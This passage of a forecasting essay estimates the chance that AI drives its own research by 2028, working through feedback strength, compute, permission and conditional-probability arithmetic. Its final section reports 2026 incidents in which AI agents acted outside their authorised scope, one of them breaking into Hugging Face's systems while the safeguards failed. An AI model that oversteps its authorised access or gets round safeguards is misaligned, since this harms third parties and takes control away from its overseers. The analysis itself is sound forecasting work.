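Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Progress speeds itself up if

$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1.$$

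Here $r$ is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent, and $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so $r$ is set to 1. The threshold for $u$ is then $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent per point. The actual figure was estimated by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave engineers little or no clear benefit, with a model 16 points higher, for which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in a 2026 survey. Since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, each point was worth about 9 per cent, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high.

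This result is sensitive to the growth rates assumed. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If that is right and research inputs triple each year, as they assumed, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, so the feedback would already be strong enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower $r$ and raise the threshold.

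The value of each point is probably also rising. Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain from its best internal model as they had from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At face value, this doubling exceeds the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model is less than about 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. But staff reports overstate the gain by an unknown amount, and an engineer's productivity is only part of research effort.

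Feedback can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that stage almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt", and it could look like the start of the scenario.

### Computing power, electricity and permission

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it by 12 between November 2026 and the end of 2028. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

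Local opposition is already affecting the supply of data centres. Developers cancelled at least 20 American projects because of it in the first three months of 2026, and have cancelled $85 billion worth over three years.

Companies must also choose to let AI direct the research. OpenAI says readers should not take its reports to mean that it intends to do so fully. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, but they show that alarming progress can lead companies to hold back. Companies may therefore become less willing to let AI direct research as it becomes more capable.

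### Other routes

A condition matters less if there is another way to meet it. AI with poor judgement might test thousands of ideas and keep whatever works, if experiments are cheap and the results are easy to check. Companies might also train AI to have better judgement, perhaps by using the verdicts of AI reviewers as a training signal. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers recognised many of the flaws that the human graders found. But both papers in the test were bad, and the reviewers may reject good papers too.

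Suppose each of these two routes has an independent 40 per cent chance of working by 2028. The chance that at least one works is then $1 - 0.6^2 = 64$ per cent, so someone who considered only one route would seriously underestimate it.

People could supply the judgement themselves while AI did everything else. Progress might then speed up greatly, but the scenario as worded would not come true. Anyone worried about the speed of progress should forecast that outcome separately.

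### Multiplying the steps

An obvious way to estimate a scenario's probability is to multiply the probabilities of its conditions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for a much harder target, AI that does nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour and is already in use on a large scale. They estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

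| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
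| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". To reach even 10 per cent, the ten figures would have to average about 79 per cent. The paper defends its method by saying that the steps are general enough to include different routes, and that each figure is adjusted for success in the earlier steps. For example, it assumes that a world close to success will build chip factories much faster than today but will also face a higher risk of war.

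The figure of 16 per cent lowers their result most. It depends on an estimate that the brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second, at least a million times Moravec's figure. They allowed for a large error in either direction, but someone who accepts Moravec's estimate would choose a much higher probability. Raising the 16 per cent to 60 per cent would bring the total to only 1.5 per cent, so no single disputed figure explains the low result.

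A shared cause can matter more. Five independent steps at 70 per cent each give

$$0.7^5 \approx 17\%.$$

Now suppose that the world is equally likely to be one where AI research is tractable and each step has a 95 per cent chance, or one where it is hard and each has a 45 per cent chance. Each step still averages 70 per cent, but the chance of all five is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95^5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.45^5) \approx 40\%.$$

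Early successes are evidence that we live in the tractable world, so they make later steps more likely. The correct conditional probabilities in this example are 70, 79, 86, 90 and 93 per cent. People who say they have used conditional probabilities often don't raise the later figures this much. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had reasons to lower some of theirs, and the calls for a slowdown in 2026 suggest they were right that progress can provoke resistance. But they treat a war or a new law as either derailing AI or not, when many such events would only delay it.

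Detail can also make a scenario seem too likely. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second group gave a higher probability on average, even though its scenario required both events. A month-by-month story about AI can have the same effect. If it contains twenty independent details that are each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are right is about 12 per cent. Readers can guard against this by estimating the probability of the outcome alone before they read the story.

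### A probability for the scenario

The two-worlds example also suits the 2028 scenario, because the largest uncertainty is whether current methods can produce research judgement. The figures below are rough estimates based on the evidence above, and each assumes that the conditions listed before it are met.

| Condition, by the end of 2028 | If current methods are enough | If a discovery is missing |
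|---|---|---|
| Long engineering projects | 95% | 90% |
| Research judgement | 75% | 10% |
| Strong enough feedback | 55% | 50% |
| Chips, data and electricity | 90% | 90% |
| Permission | 70% | 70% |
| All five | 25% | 3% |

If the two worlds are equally likely, the total is about 14 per cent. It is 20 per cent for someone 80 per cent confident in current methods, and 7 per cent for someone 20 per cent confident.

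Other forecasts are a useful check, although they concern different outcomes. In August 2025, METR asked whether growth in effective computing power, which includes better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He was forecasting only capability, roughly the first two rows of the table, which give 40 per cent.

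A forecaster should decide in advance what would change the estimate:

- Original authors accept AI's answers to their research questions in a larger test. This would remove most of the doubt about judgement and raise the total to about 30 per cent.
- Anthropic's progress continues to accelerate when its computing power and staff stop growing faster. This would be better evidence of strong feedback than any staff survey.
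- Time horizons keep doubling through 2027, but experts still reject AI's open-ended research. This would suggest that something is missing, and lower the estimate.
- A government requires people to approve each major research decision. This could rule out the scenario as worded without slowing AI's abilities much.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to prepare for several possible futures instead of planning around one number. Governments prepare for wars and terrorist attacks they consider unlikely, and 14 per cent is easily high enough to justify similar plans. Sarma and colleagues also warn that a probability alone does not show which actions would change it, so forecasters should estimate the chance with and without a given policy.

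### Agents outside their authorised scope

For decades, AI that broke into computers against its makers' wishes appeared mainly in films. In 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorised scope, and OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Featured Research* lists an independent investigation of that attack, published in August.

The same steps would have worked fairly well for this scenario. It required agents with hacking skill, access to tools and networks, a task that a break-in might help them complete, and safeguards that could fail. None of these required a new discovery, and AI had already scored 82 per cent on the Cybench security benchmark by the end of 2025. In January 2026, someone who considered these conditions could have found the scenario plausible, while someone who pictured a machine becoming conscious and deciding to escape would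 probably have dismissed it. This is easier to see in hindsight.

The incidents confirm that capable agents sometimes break rules while pursuing a task, and that companies' safeguards do not always stop them. They don't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own or wanted to escape human control. They also don't show that AI could resist a determined attempt to shut it down, since the companies contained the agents once they understood what was happening. The incidents can't establish how common such behaviour is, because that would require knowing how often agents could have broken rules but didn't.
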